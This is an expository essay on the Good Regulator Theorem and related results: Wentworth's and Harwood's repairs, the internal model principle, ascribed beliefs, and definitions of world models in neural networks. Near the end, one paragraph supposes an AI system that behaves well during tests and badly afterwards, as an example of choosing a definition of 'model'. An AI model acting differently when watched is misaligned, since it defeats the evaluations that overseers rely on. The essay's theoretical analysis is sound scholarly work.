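These changes can be odd. Suppose the hunter always hits nearby birds, always misses distant ones, and can choose whether to hit those at middle range. We record only hits and misses. Early in the season, 50% of birds are near, 20% are distant and 30% are at middle range. If the hunter hits the birds at middle range, 80% of shots are hits and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the hunter misses them, 50% of shots are hits and the entropy is 1 bit.

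Later in the season the birds grow warier, so that 20% are near and 50% are distant. Hitting the birds at middle range now gives an even split of hits and misses, while missing them gives 80% misses. The optimal regulator therefore starts to miss these birds on purpose. Its policy is a mapping in both periods, as the theorem requires.

A hunter who wanted as many hits as possible could decide what to do about birds at middle range without knowing how common birds at other ranges were. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* identifies this as a general difference between maximising expected utility (the average value of the results) and minimising entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best action for each situation separately, but one that minimises entropy has to consider all the situations together, because distributions that are each predictable can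 combine into an unpredictable one.

### Feedback and thermostats

Conant and Ashby apply the theorem to error control as well as cause control because they prove it without specifying how the regulator gets its information. They consider the modelling "stronger" under cause control, since the regulator and the system then respond to a common input.

It is less clear whether this covers ordinary feedback. The explainer uses a thermostat as its standard example, with the outside temperature as the system's state and the room temperature as the outcome. Richard Kennaway objected in the comments that a room thermostat measures the room temperature, not the outside temperature. The room temperature is the outcome, and the theorem's diagram has no arrow from the outcome back to the regulator. In his view, the theorem therefore excludes every control system that senses what it controls. Harwood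 replied that his diagram showed a single time step, and that one could link many such steps into a chain. Kennaway answered that a thermostat works in continuous time rather than in steps, and that a chain of steps still contains the loop.

Harwood's answer seems right for a single step. We can take the room's present temperature as the state, the heating as the action and the temperature a minute later as the outcome. But the thermostat's behaviour in one minute affects which temperatures are likely in the next, whereas in the proof the probabilities of the states stay fixed when the policy changes. We therefore can't use the proof to work out which policy would be best over a whole evening.

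The theorem fits more easily when a regulator acts without checking the result. Commenters gave the examples of a dishwasher that runs its programme whether or not the plates are coming clean, and a robot that estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels.

### Which kind of isomorphism

Before stating the theorem, Conant and Ashby consider several definitions of when one thing might count as a model of another. They begin with groups, which are sets whose elements can be combined by an operation such as addition. One group is a homomorph of another if a mapping between them preserves the operation, so that combining two elements and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping them first and then combining. If the mapping is also one to one and covers the whole second group, the two are isomorphic. The logarithm is one such mapping, because it turns multiplication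 of positive numbers into addition of real numbers.

For machines with internal states, the analogous definition requires three mappings, one each for states, inputs and outputs. Corresponding inputs must take the two machines through corresponding states to corresponding outputs. A looser definition treats the machines as black boxes, ignoring their internal states and comparing only their inputs and outputs. The paper also considers a version in which the second box decodes the output of the first and recovers its input.

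This variety is what led them to concede that adjusting the definitions might make almost any assertion true. They reply that one case is enough of a whole "to be worth special statement", and that case is the theorem. In their notation, the relation it establishes is

ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every input i,

where σ(i) is the system's response to the input and ρ(i) is the regulator's. For the hunter, i might be a noise that startles the bird, σ(i) the bird's flight to the left and ρ(i) the aim to the left. The mapping h gives the aim for each flight path. Conant and Ashby describe this as essentially the black-box form, so the definition of "model" that they finally adopt makes no reference to the regulator's internal states.

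## Where the title says more than the proof

The mathematical physicist John Baez had trouble finding the theorem in the 1970 paper when he wrote about it in a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*. According to a comment under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he got stuck because Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not clearly state their hypotheses or their conclusion. He guessed at the theorem's "essential core" and worked from that. Virgo and colleagues credit Baez, and Wentworth five years later, with noticing that the paper does not prove what its title claims. Wentworth wrote that the paper's "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper.

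Others think the theorem has little content. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* is a forum post by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby worked. The student asked people there about the idea, calling it the "internal model principle". Neither a friend nor a teacher recognised it, and the teacher called it trivial after hearing an explanation. Wentworth commented that he "totally" endorsed this view of the original theorem, and somewhat endorsed it even for his own version.

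### A rule that ignores the state

Suppose the hunter, who could previously aim only left or right, can now also fire a wide shot that hits the bird whichever way it flies.

| | Bird flies left | Bird flies right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim left | Hit | Miss on the left |
| Aim right | Miss on the right | Hit |
| Wide shot | Hit | Hit |

Suppose a bird can take either of two flight paths, and a wide shot hits it on both. A hunter who always fires the wide shot never misses, so the entropy of the outcome is zero and the hunter is optimal. Firing the same shot for both paths still counts as a mapping from paths to actions, so the hunter is a model of the bird by Conant and Ashby's definition, even if the hunter can't see the bird.

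*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* generalizes the point by noting that a constant function is "isomorphic" to every function under the relation that Conant and Ashby call isomorphism. The relation lacks symmetry, which the post mistakenly calls transitivity. The shot is a function of the flight, but not the reverse. If the state makes no difference to the outcome, a regulator doesn't need to use the state, and nobody can recover the state from its actions. The post therefore rejects the abstract's claim that making a model is necessary.

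A defender could answer that this hunter has nothing to model, because the bird's direction no longer matters. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues roughly this, saying that a regulator only needs to model outcomes and how much they are worth. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent can find a good policy if it can compute a value function, which gives the reward it can expect from each situation onwards. The post considers a model of the environment itself less important. This is a sensible account of good regulation, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the regulator must model the system.

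How much a mapping reveals depends on the table of outcomes. Without the wide shot, the only optimal rule is to aim where the bird flies, so anyone who sees the aim can tell where the bird flew. The theorem holds with or without the wide shot, so a writer who wants the stronger conclusion has to show separately that different states require different actions.

### A rule that copies its input

Wentworth objects to the opposite extreme, a regulator that only passes on what it receives. A gun mount that turns to whatever angle the bird is flying at does this, and would do so however complicated the system was. Yet its rule is one to one, so it meets even a strict standard of isomorphism. In the 1970 proof, the regulator receives the system's state as its input, so it has nothing to work out. Wentworth points out that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that responds to a disturbance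 and then, without mentioning the change, prove a theorem about one that responds to the state.

His first repair goes back to the original problem. The regulator receives an observation, X, which contains enough information to determine the state, S. Suppose a rustle, a wingbeat or a dog's bark always comes from the side the bird is about to fly to, so that there are six possible sounds but only two flight paths. The 1970 proof still works, and it shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of S even though its only input is X. A hunter without the wide shot must aim left after any of the three sounds on the left, and so has to sort the sounds by which way the bird will fly.

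A commenter under the same post credits someone called Vivek with a further variant, in which only some features of the state and the action affect the outcome. For example, the outcome might depend on the bird's direction of flight and the hunter's aim, but not on the bird's plumage or the hunter's grip on the gun. In the simplest optimal regulator, the hunter's aim is then a function of the bird's direction alone.

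These changes make it harder to satisfy the definition of "model" by copying alone, but they don't exclude the constant rule, because a hunter with the wide shot can ignore all six sounds. Wentworth also stresses that the repaired theorem shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that works out S before acting. A hunter who has memorised the aim for each of the six sounds would satisfy the theorem.

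### What "simplest" contributes

Suppose a hunter can aim left, aim right, or fire a wide shot that hits birds flying either way. A hunter who tosses a coin between aiming left and firing wide when birds fly left is still optimal, and only the preference for simplicity excludes such a hunter. That preference is weaker than it sounds, because it only rules out chance. There are nine ways to assign an action to each of the two flight paths. Four of them always hit, and the proof treats all four as equally simple. By most ordinary standards, the simplest of the four is to fire wide every time. If "simplest" meant varying one's actions the least, the simplest optimal regulators would be those that respond to the state as little as possible.

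*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* argues that the qualification "simplest" is unnecessary because the result holds for every optimal rule. This is a mistake whenever several inputs lead to the same state. Suppose ten inputs lead in pairs to five states, and each state has two equally good actions. A regulator can choose either action separately for each input, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic optimal rules. Only 2⁵ = 32 of these always take the same action in the same state. A hunter who aims at the bird's head after a rustle and at its body after a wingbeat is following one of the other 992. "Simplest" therefore has to exclude needless differences in response to the input as well as random choices, and Wentworth extends it this way in his repairs.

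The qualification doesn't matter to a designer, because some mapping always does as well as any other rule. But someone examining a finished system can't assume it has one of the 32 rules, because all 1,024 perform equally well. Harwood's explainer leaves readers to "argue amongst yourselves" about whether the criterion is convincing.

### When the regulator cannot see the state

The assumption that the regulator sees the whole state fits awkwardly with the assumption that the state and the regulator's action fully determine the outcome. Wentworth notes that we can always make the outcome deterministic by counting every source of chance as part of the state, S. If a gust of wind can blow the shot off course, we include the gust in S. But the regulator in the 1970 theorem sees all of S, so the hunter would have to know about the gust before firing.

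Wentworth's second repair drops both assumptions and replaces low entropy with high expected utility. After an observation x, the regulator chooses the action r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) u(r, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, P(s|x) is the posterior, and u(r, s) is the average value of taking action r in state s. The observation affects this formula only through the posterior. Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose exactly the same problem, and a regulator without unnecessary complexity responds to them in the same way. Its action is a function of the posterior.

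Suppose a clean hit is worth 10 points, a hit with the wide shot is worth 7 because it spoils the meat, and a miss is worth nothing. If the bird will fly left with probability p, aiming left is worth 10p points on average, aiming right 10(1 − p) and the wide shot 7. The hunter should aim left if p is above 0.7, aim right if it is below 0.3, and otherwise fire wide. Before any sound, p is 0.5 and the wide shot is best. If p rises to 0.8, the hunter should aim left, whether the evidence was a rustle on the left or a pointing dog.

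We cannot work out the exact value of p from the hunter's action. Someone who sees the hunter aim left learns that p was above 0.7, but not whether it was 0.75 or 0.99. A hunter who had memorised an action for each sound, with no notion of probability, could behave the same way.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for minimum entropy, because the best response to one observation may then depend on the responses to others. He thought this resembled a problem in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Harwood proves in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold. A regulator with the minimum possible entropy and no unnecessary complexity acts as a function of the posterior, even if it sees only part of the system and chance affects the outcome.

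To see why, suppose every bird either rustles or squawks before it flies, each half the time, and 80% of birds fly left after either sound. The hunter has only the two original aims.

| Rule | Outcomes | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always aim left | 80% hits, 20% misses on the left | 0.72 bits |
| Always aim right | 20% hits, 80% misses on the right | 0.72 bits |
| Aim left after a rustle, right after a squawk | 50% hits, 10% misses on the left, 40% misses on the right | 1.36 bits |

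The third rule's outcomes are an even mixture of those of the first two, so at least one of the consistent rules must do better, because entropy is concave. If the two aims had led to the same distribution of outcomes, their entropy would have been equal, and switching between them would have counted as unnecessary complexity. Harwood adds that the "posterior" here is only a conditional probability, and the regulator doesn't have to hold or update any belief.

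This resolves the problem of imperfect knowledge under the original criterion. But the hunter who always aims right misses four birds out of five and still does as well by that criterion as the one who always aims left.

### Low entropy and bad results

Another such case, which Harwood's explainer takes from a primer by Daniel Scholten, is a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C). A commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to keep them clean will sometimes fail, but one that does nothing gets the same result every time.

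The example fits the 1970 assumptions if the weather is the system's state. On one day in ten, a storm leaves the streets dirty whatever the regulator does. On other days they end up clean if it sweeps and dirty if it doesn't. Sweeping every day gives clean streets nine days in ten and an entropy of 0.47 bits. Doing nothing gives dirty streets every day and an entropy of zero, so the optimal regulator never sweeps, and because its rule is constant, it also counts as a model of the weather.

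Another commenter replied that a "good regulator" means one that keeps the outcome regular. Conant and Ashby had defined success as minimal entropy and never claimed that this was the same as high utility. That is a fair defence of their definition, but not of how they used the theorem. They introduced regulation with a set of good outcomes, and they applied their result to the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival. If we record only whether an animal lives or dies, certain death has zero entropy, so it meets their definition of success as well as certain survival does.

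In the comments on his later post, Harwood argued that achieving a goal often requires reducing entropy. A thermostat could average 25°C by making every temperature between −25°C and 75°C equally likely, but a better one would keep the room close to 25°C. His critic replied that a worse thermostat could keep the room just as steadily at 40°C. Harwood agreed that the theorem could have a better name and suggested the "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem", but thought it was too late to change the name after 55 years.

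Wentworth had a more technical reply to the rubbish example. The theorem lets us choose which variable's entropy to minimise, so we can choose one that reflects utility. We first subtract a constant from all the utilities to make them negative. We then attach random coin flips to each result, with one bit of entropy for every point by which its utility falls below zero. A result with a utility of −2.5 comes with two fair coin flips and one biased flip with half a bit of entropy. Worse results add more entropy, so a regulator that minimises the entropy of the new variable should also maximise expected utility.

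A commenter found that this construction needed a correction. The entropy of the new variable is the average entropy of the coin flips plus the entropy of the original results, and the second part is unwanted. Suppose clean streets have a utility of 0 and dirty streets −1, so that each dirty day comes with one fair coin flip. Doing nothing then gives 1 bit. If storms come on one day in ten, sweeping gives 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.57 bits, and the construction correctly selects it. If storms come every second day, sweeping gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, and the construction again selects doing nothing, even though sweeping still has the higher expected utility.

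The commenter's correction makes the number of coin-flip bits for a result z depend on how likely that result is:

−m u(z) + log₂ p(z) − c.

Here m is any positive number and c is a constant that keeps the total from falling below zero. The logarithm cancels the entropy of the original results, so minimising the entropy of the new variable is equivalent to maximising expected utility. With m = 1, c = −1 and storms every second day, that entropy is 1.5 bits for sweeping and 2 bits for doing nothing.

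But p(z) depends on what the regulator does. A dirty day comes with one coin flip if the regulator sweeps and two if it never does. The commenter found this "a bit weird" and wasn't sure that the total could always stay above zero. No single c works for every policy, because log₂ p(z) falls without limit as a result becomes rarer. A suitable c exists if we compare only mappings and the system has finitely many states, because then no result that occurs can be rarer than the rarest state.

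We could also leave out p(z) and use more coin flips. If each dirty day comes with ten flips and there are storms every second day, doing nothing gives 10 bits and sweeping gives 1 + 5 = 6. The entropy of the results themselves has an upper limit when the number of possible results is fixed, so enough flips will outweigh it wherever one rule has a definite advantage in expected utility.

However, Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof requires the state and the action to determine the outcome. The coin flips break that requirement, and Wentworth admitted that the proof "does not work with the construction I just gave". *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance in the outcome, so it covers the version with a fixed number of flips for each result. Anyone who cares about utility would probably find it easier to assume expected utility from the start, as Wentworth does in his own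 repairs.

### Inside the regulator

The 1970 theorem, Wentworth's posterior version and Harwood's generalisation all relate a regulator's inputs to its actions. Harwood calls these results behavioural rather than structural. They don't constrain the regulator's internal structure, except that it must be compatible with the behaviour.

Conant and Ashby claimed more in their discussion than they proved. They wrote that success in regulation implies "that a sufficiently similar model must have been built", either explicitly or as the regulator improved. This claim concerns the regulator's history and contents, and their proof has no variable for either.

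Later summaries make the same jump. Ruffini states the theorem correctly as a mapping, then gives the informal version, that every good regulator "is (contains) a model of the system". *From Maps to Metabolism* says a thermostat "contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense". The proof supports this only in the sense that the switch's position depends on the temperature. Whether a puddle is frozen also depends on the temperature, but few people would say the puddle contains a model of it.

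*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* traces the problem to the mathematics, where a function is only a collection of input-output pairs and "doesn't know anything". The post suggests this may also matter for eliciting latent knowledge, the alignment problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. If the post is right, we have to look for knowledge in the machinery that computes the function, and the theorem leaves that machinery out.

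Fixing this gap requires a different setup, in which a regulator's performance depends on what it stores internally. Wentworth's two-stage theorem provides one by requiring the regulator to store information before it learns which task it faces. The 1970 theorem has no such stage. In the comments on his own explainer, Harwood agreed with a surprised reader that the 1970 result "has nothing to do with modelling and is not very interesting".

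### Regulators that sense their results

A commenter under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* asked for a practical example of the theorem and doubted that one existed. Besides Kennaway's objection about feedback, the commenter pointed out that the theorem doesn't include time and that the outcome has no effect on the system.

Harwood replied that the setting was a toy model and that no practical example was likely to satisfy all these objections. If the same step repeated with no memory of earlier outcomes, the best regulator would keep the outcome as constant as possible. For systems that change continuously, he recommended the internal model principle instead. The critic thought the theorem was "pretty useless, period". Harwood was sure that it was useless for most practical control theory, but he was interested in it for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents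 are and how they behave.

The reply concedes the point about scope. The critic also asked why the regulator should have to work "in the dark". Harwood answered that a regulator that sees the state and knows how the system works can predict the outcome without having to observe it. Feedback, however, makes much of that knowledge unnecessary. In the discussion under Harwood's explainer, Kennaway pointed out that a thermostat would work just as well with a heater twice as powerful, and would cope with colder weather.

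Another commenter there imagined a thermostat that measures only conditions outside and uses a good model of the house to decide how much heat to supply. Kennaway replied that, to do without an indoor thermometer, the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the output of the heater and the warmth of any people or pets in the room. The theorem's regulator is closer to this second device. The intuition that regulation requires a model is therefore strongest for regulators that can't measure their results, but most working control systems can measure theirs.

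Kennaway pointed to a commercial temperature controller as an example of precise feedback control without a model. It senses only the temperature and uses a standard method that sets the action from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. His opponent replied that such controllers are not optimal in general, and the theorem is about optimal regulators. That is correct, but the same restriction excludes any trained AI system that is very good without being optimal, because the lemma at the centre of the 1970 proof applies only to a regulator that no change could improve.

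The theorem applies to some feedback systems only trivially. If the regulator's only input is the system's state, any deterministic rule is already a function of that state, whether or not it regulates well. Wentworth remarks that Conant and Ashby did not mention this limitation when they said their result covered several arrangements.

### The claim that the theorem supports

The theorem supports only one of the five claims, the mapping claim. Wentworth and Harwood extend the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge, but their result is still a mapping, from the posterior to the action.

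The hunter who always fires the wide shot meets all the conditions of the 1970 theorem and is a counterexample to the information, storage and use claims. The policy contains no information about how often birds fly left, and the hunter remembers nothing about the bird and makes no prediction before firing. The hunter doesn't refute the description claim, because an observer could still attribute some trivial belief to this hunter. But the theorem covers only a single decision, and whether an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to a regulator depends on how those beliefs would change from one observation to the next.

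## Deciding what counts as having a model

The hunter who always fires the wide shot counts as a model of the bird because Conant and Ashby defined "model" loosely. A stricter definition would exclude this hunter, but it would also make their theorem false, because the hunter regulates as well as anyone. Whether good regulators have models therefore depends heavily on the definition of "model".

Common usage doesn't settle what counts as having a model. *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI research, finds no universally accepted definition of a world model. In reinforcement learning, the term typically means a learned component that predicts the next state and the reward, which a system can use to plan. Other researchers apply it to video generators that don't represent actions.

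### An integrator and a constant push

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle uses a stricter definition than the 1970 theorem. Under this definition, a controller has a model of a disturbance if it reproduces how the disturbance changes over time. The most familiar case is a controller that cancels a constant push. The trade publication Machine Design gives the example of a positioning stage, a platform that a motor moves to a set position while gravity or a cable pulls on it.

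Suppose a cable pulls the stage back with a force of 6 newtons, and the controller pushes forward with 2 newtons for every millimetre by which the stage falls short. The stage comes to rest where the two forces balance, 3 mm short of its target. A controller that pushed with 20 newtons per millimetre would reduce the error to 0.3 mm. But no controller of this kind can reduce the error to zero, because it pushes only when there is an error.

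Engineers solve this with an integrator, which adds up the error over time and pushes in proportion to the total. The total keeps growing while the stage is short of its target, so the stage can come to rest only when the error is zero. At that point the integrator supplies exactly 6 newtons. If the cable later pulls with 7 newtons, the stage slips and the total grows until the integrator supplies 7.

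The integrator has a "model" of the disturbance here in the sense that both follow the same equation. A constant disturbance w obeys dw/dt = 0, and the integrator's force v obeys dv/dt = 0 whenever the error is zero. If the cable's pull grew by 1 newton every second, a single integrator would leave a permanent error, because its force can grow only while there is an error. Perfect cancellation would then take two integrators in series.

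An engineer who knew the exact pull of the cable could replace the integrator with a fixed push of 6 newtons. But an error would remain if the cable pulled slightly harder or the motor were slightly weak. Francis and Wonham therefore require the error to disappear even when some of the system's parameters vary a little. They prove that any linear controller that achieves this must use feedback from the variable it regulates and include in the feedback path a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

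Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result constrains what is inside the controller, but the model it guarantees is small. An integrator captures that the disturbance is constant, and nothing about cables or motors. It also does not represent what different actions would do, so it is far from a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

### The principle without linear equations

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle using only sets and functions, so that it can apply to any system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. The restated theorem has four conditions:

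- Stability: from every starting state, the whole system eventually settles into a pattern that the outside world drives.
- Perfect regulation: within this pattern, the system is always on target.
- Error feedback: while the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Detectability: any two different states of the outside world sooner or later go with different controller states.

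The proof starts by supposing that two states of the world could occur with the same controller state. Nothing outside affects the controller while the system is on target, so the controller would pass through the same sequence of states forever in both cases. Detectability rules this out. Each state of the world must therefore have its own controller state, and the controller's states must follow one another just as the world's do.

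*Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, a forum post, gives the example of a target that moves around a ring of squares, one square per step. An agent waits for the target to reach the agent's square, then moves at the same pace, so it stays with the target without having to look at it again. Wonham makes a similar point when he quotes Mark Twain's river pilot, who learned the river so well that he could steer by "the shape that's in your head".

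The forum post's author struggled to come up with non-trivial examples and asked readers to send some. One reason they are hard to find is the error feedback condition. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a controller that has to keep a noisy system within some margin violates this condition, because it must keep reacting even while it succeeds. A robot that watches the road while driving well violates it too, and so would almost any trained agent that responds to new observations.

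Baltieri and colleagues also distinguish this condition from another assumption, that each state of the environment fits exactly one state of the whole system once the system has settled. They consider this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. Without it, the theorem still shows that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

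### A rock that models the waves

Imran Thobani argued in 2024 that definitions of this kind are so permissive that things with no internal model satisfy them. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, a forum post, retells his example of a radioactive rock by the sea.

High and low waves reach the shore in alternate hours. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. Because radioactivity decays predictably, the rock also works as a clock, and we record only whether it shows an even or an odd number of hours since the first wave. Someone who knows this and the rock's location can work out the current wave:

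| Hours since the first wave | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | High wave | Low wave |
| Odd | Low wave | High wave |

After the first hour, the rock changes without influence from the waves, but its state always matches theirs. By the principle's definition, the rock is a controller that models the waves. In the post's retelling of the argument, we could construct similar examples for almost any controller that contains a clock, because many predictable environments can be matched to a suitably simplified version of the time.

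The post describes the match as one to one, but the rock has four states and there are only two kinds of wave. We can fix this by including whether the hour is even or odd in the environment's state.

It is less clear that the rock meets Wonham's stability condition. Suppose someone carries a rock from the seabed up to the beach. Its state now indicates the wrong wave every hour, and nothing corrects it. If a moved rock counts as a possible starting state, the example fails. But the theorem lets the user decide which states are possible, so a critic can leave moved rocks out. The forum explainer *The Internal Model Principle* also presents a version, based on an earlier paper by Wonham, that does not list stability as a condition, and the rock satisfies that version.

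*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* adds an example with two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other by the principle's definition, but hitting the Brighton clock with a hammer has no effect on the one in Aberystwyth. By contrast, a stronger pull on the cable changes the force the integrator supplies. This suggests adding a causal condition to the definition, so that a change in the world must change the model. The theorem can't provide such a condition for a system on target, because it assumes that the controller receives nothing from outside while the system is on target.

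The post accepts the proof but objects to the definition. This objection also applies to the 1970 theorem, whose definition is even looser, since the hunter with the wide shot satisfies it without a clock. The objection applies less to the linear version of the principle, because an engineer who uses that version already has a working controller and wants to know what the controller needs to contain.

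### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Virgo and colleagues respond to such cases in the opposite way, by keeping a permissive definition and accepting that some models will be trivial.

They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent has a set of internal states, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that gives its next state after each sensor reading. The environment has its own states, and a rule that turns its current state and the agent's action into a new state and a sensor reading. At each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent updates its state.

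A simple example is a thermostat that controls a room whose temperature rises by one degree per step with the heating on and falls by one degree with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees or less, turns it off at 20 or more, and leaves it as it was at 19. An observer decides that the good temperatures are 18 to 20. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heating on, the thermostat and room cycle through four combinations: on at 18, on at 19, off at 20 and off at 19.

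Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combinations of agent state and environment state that contains only good combinations and is impossible to leave once entered.

A belief map assigns each of the agent's internal states a set of environment states, which the observer interprets as the states the agent considers possible. We can work out the thermostat's map from its cycle. "On" maps to the belief that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees, and "off" maps to the belief that it is at 19 or 20.

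The beliefs must also change consistently. With the heating on, a reasoner who believed that the room was at 18 or 19 would expect 19 or 20 next. If the sensor then showed 20, the reasoner would conclude that the room was at 20, which the belief for "off" allows. If it showed 19, the reasoner would conclude that the room was at 19, but the thermostat would stay on, and its belief would still be 18 or 19. Virgo and colleagues accept this less precise belief because they allow agents to forget. They forbid only a belief that excludes a state the reasoner would still consider possible.

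The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe to it consistent beliefs about the environment under which its goal is always satisfied. At least one of the agent's states must have a nonempty belief. The proof mostly consists of interpreting the same set in two ways. Saying that the pair of agent and environment states never leaves this set is equivalent to saying that the environment's true state never falls outside the agent's beliefs.

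If an electrician crosses the thermostat's wires, the room eventually leaves the 18 to 20 range from every starting combination, so no suitable set or beliefs exist for that goal. But the observer chooses the goal, the boundary between agent and environment, and, where several sets would work, the set from which the beliefs come.

### Agents that seem to have no model

Virgo and colleagues, who published their theorem in the proceedings of an artificial life conference, cite work by Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer for examples of agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Braitenberg, for instance, described carts whose light sensors drive their wheels directly. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp, though nothing in it looks like a map of the room.

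The theorem accommodates such agents because it sets no minimum for how much the beliefs must contain. Virgo and colleagues' extreme case is a doorstop, which has a single state and therefore a single belief that never changes. The observer can say the doorstop believes the door is in one of the states in which doorstops work. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Braitenberg's carts lie in between. An observer might say that a cart whose left sensor receives more light believes the lamp is on the left, and the next reading replaces that belief.

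This is a fair way to handle the counterexamples, but it removes most of the theorem's force in an argument about AI. If a system regulates well, we can infer only that it has a model, which may be as trivial as the doorstop's or as elaborate as the detective's. Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model, since a person can make a doorstop without one.

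The theorem also doesn't specify a mechanism. A strip of bending metal and a microprocessor can implement the same thermostat, with the same two states and the same rules, so an observer can ascribe the same beliefs to both, even though the microprocessor might simulate the room before each decision while the strip only bends. The observer bases the beliefs on facts about the agent and the environment together, and doesn't have to find a component that holds them.

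A belief map assigns each physical state of a system a probability distribution over something hidden, an idea that goes back to Virgo (2021) and others. Baltieri and colleagues use a version without probabilities to connect the internal model principle to Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs using evidence. They define a model as a simplifying map that merges some of a system's states but preserves how the system changes. Reading the map backwards gives the set of system states that each controller state might stand for. They prove that these sets behave like consistently updated beliefs, so every model in the internal model principle's sense can also be interpreted in terms of beliefs.

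The converse fails. Beliefs derived from the principle do not depend on observations, since the controller runs on its own while on target, and they never overlap. The thermostat's beliefs depend on its sensor and overlap at 19 degrees, so it has beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' sense but no model in the principle's sense. Baltieri and colleagues add that even the principle's "internal" model is a map that a designer or theorist draws between two systems, so it need not correspond to a mechanism inside the controller.

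### A definition for neural networks

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg look for the model inside the system. Their *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* defines "world model" for a neural network that turns inputs into outputs through layers of internal activations.

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images of a living room and controls the motors. We can simplify the room to a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, recovers that position from its activations. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the position on its own, and we would learn little about the network from its success.

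Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. Counts of which words appear together in text, for example, already contain rough traces of geography, so a network might pass these on without computing anything of interest.
- The model is emergent if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. A network trained to rate the mood of a text will naturally represent mood.
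- The model is causal if the output depends on it. In a network trained to continue Amazon reviews, researchers forced a single neuron to a low or high value, and the reviews became negative or positive.

A model may also be local, working only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If they are right, researchers who find a model while a system plays a board game learn little from it about what the system represents while it writes code.

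Li and colleagues set the 1970 theorem aside as not immediately useful for neural networks, and their own definition rules out any general theorem that good performance implies having a model. They give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

### Choosing a definition for an argument

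The definitions give different results even for ordinary systems. The last column of this table extends Li and colleagues' definition, with all three conditions, to systems that aren't neural networks.

| System | Internal model principle | Ascribed beliefs | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doorstop | Only trivially | Only trivially | No, its state never varies |
| Radioactive rock | Yes, unless moved rocks count | Yes, for a suitable choice of goal | No, it has no output |
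| Thermostat that waits at 19 degrees | No, it reacts while on target | Yes | No, its output reveals its state |
| Integrator | Yes | Yes | No, at rest its output is the force it stores |
| Blindfold chess program with a table of moves | No, it reacts to every move | Yes | Yes, if the board is easy to recover |

The integrator, control theory's standard example of an internal model, fails the test for neural networks. The chess program passes that test but does not have an internal model in the control theory sense. Proving that a system has a model in one of these senses is therefore no evidence that it has one in another.

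A writer can choose a definition by working backwards from the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that an AI system will behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The system then needs an internal state that differs between testing and deployment and affects its behaviour, so the definition must include a causal condition. An ascribed belief would not be enough, because even if a system behaves identically in both settings, an observer can say that it always believes it is "in a test or in deployment", much as an observer can say that the doorstop always believes the same thing about the door.

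A weaker definition is enough for other purposes. Someone who only wants a compact way to describe and predict a system's behaviour can use ascribed beliefs, as long as they state which goal they have assumed and check that the beliefs aren't trivial. An engineer who needs to cancel a known type of disturbance can use the internal model principle without modification.

The writer should also state what the model is supposed to be a model of. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two interacting. In the paper's example, the environment holds a hidden bit. The agent can leave the bit alone or reset it at random, and it receives a noisy reading after each action. The longer the agent leaves the bit alone, the more evidence it gathers about it, so a model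 that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But the paper's controller never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, and a model of the controller and environment together needs only five states.

A researcher who found those five states inside a trained system could easily mistake them for a model of the environment. The researcher could use them to predict the system's usual routine perfectly, but not to predict what would happen if the system left the bit alone ten times in a row.

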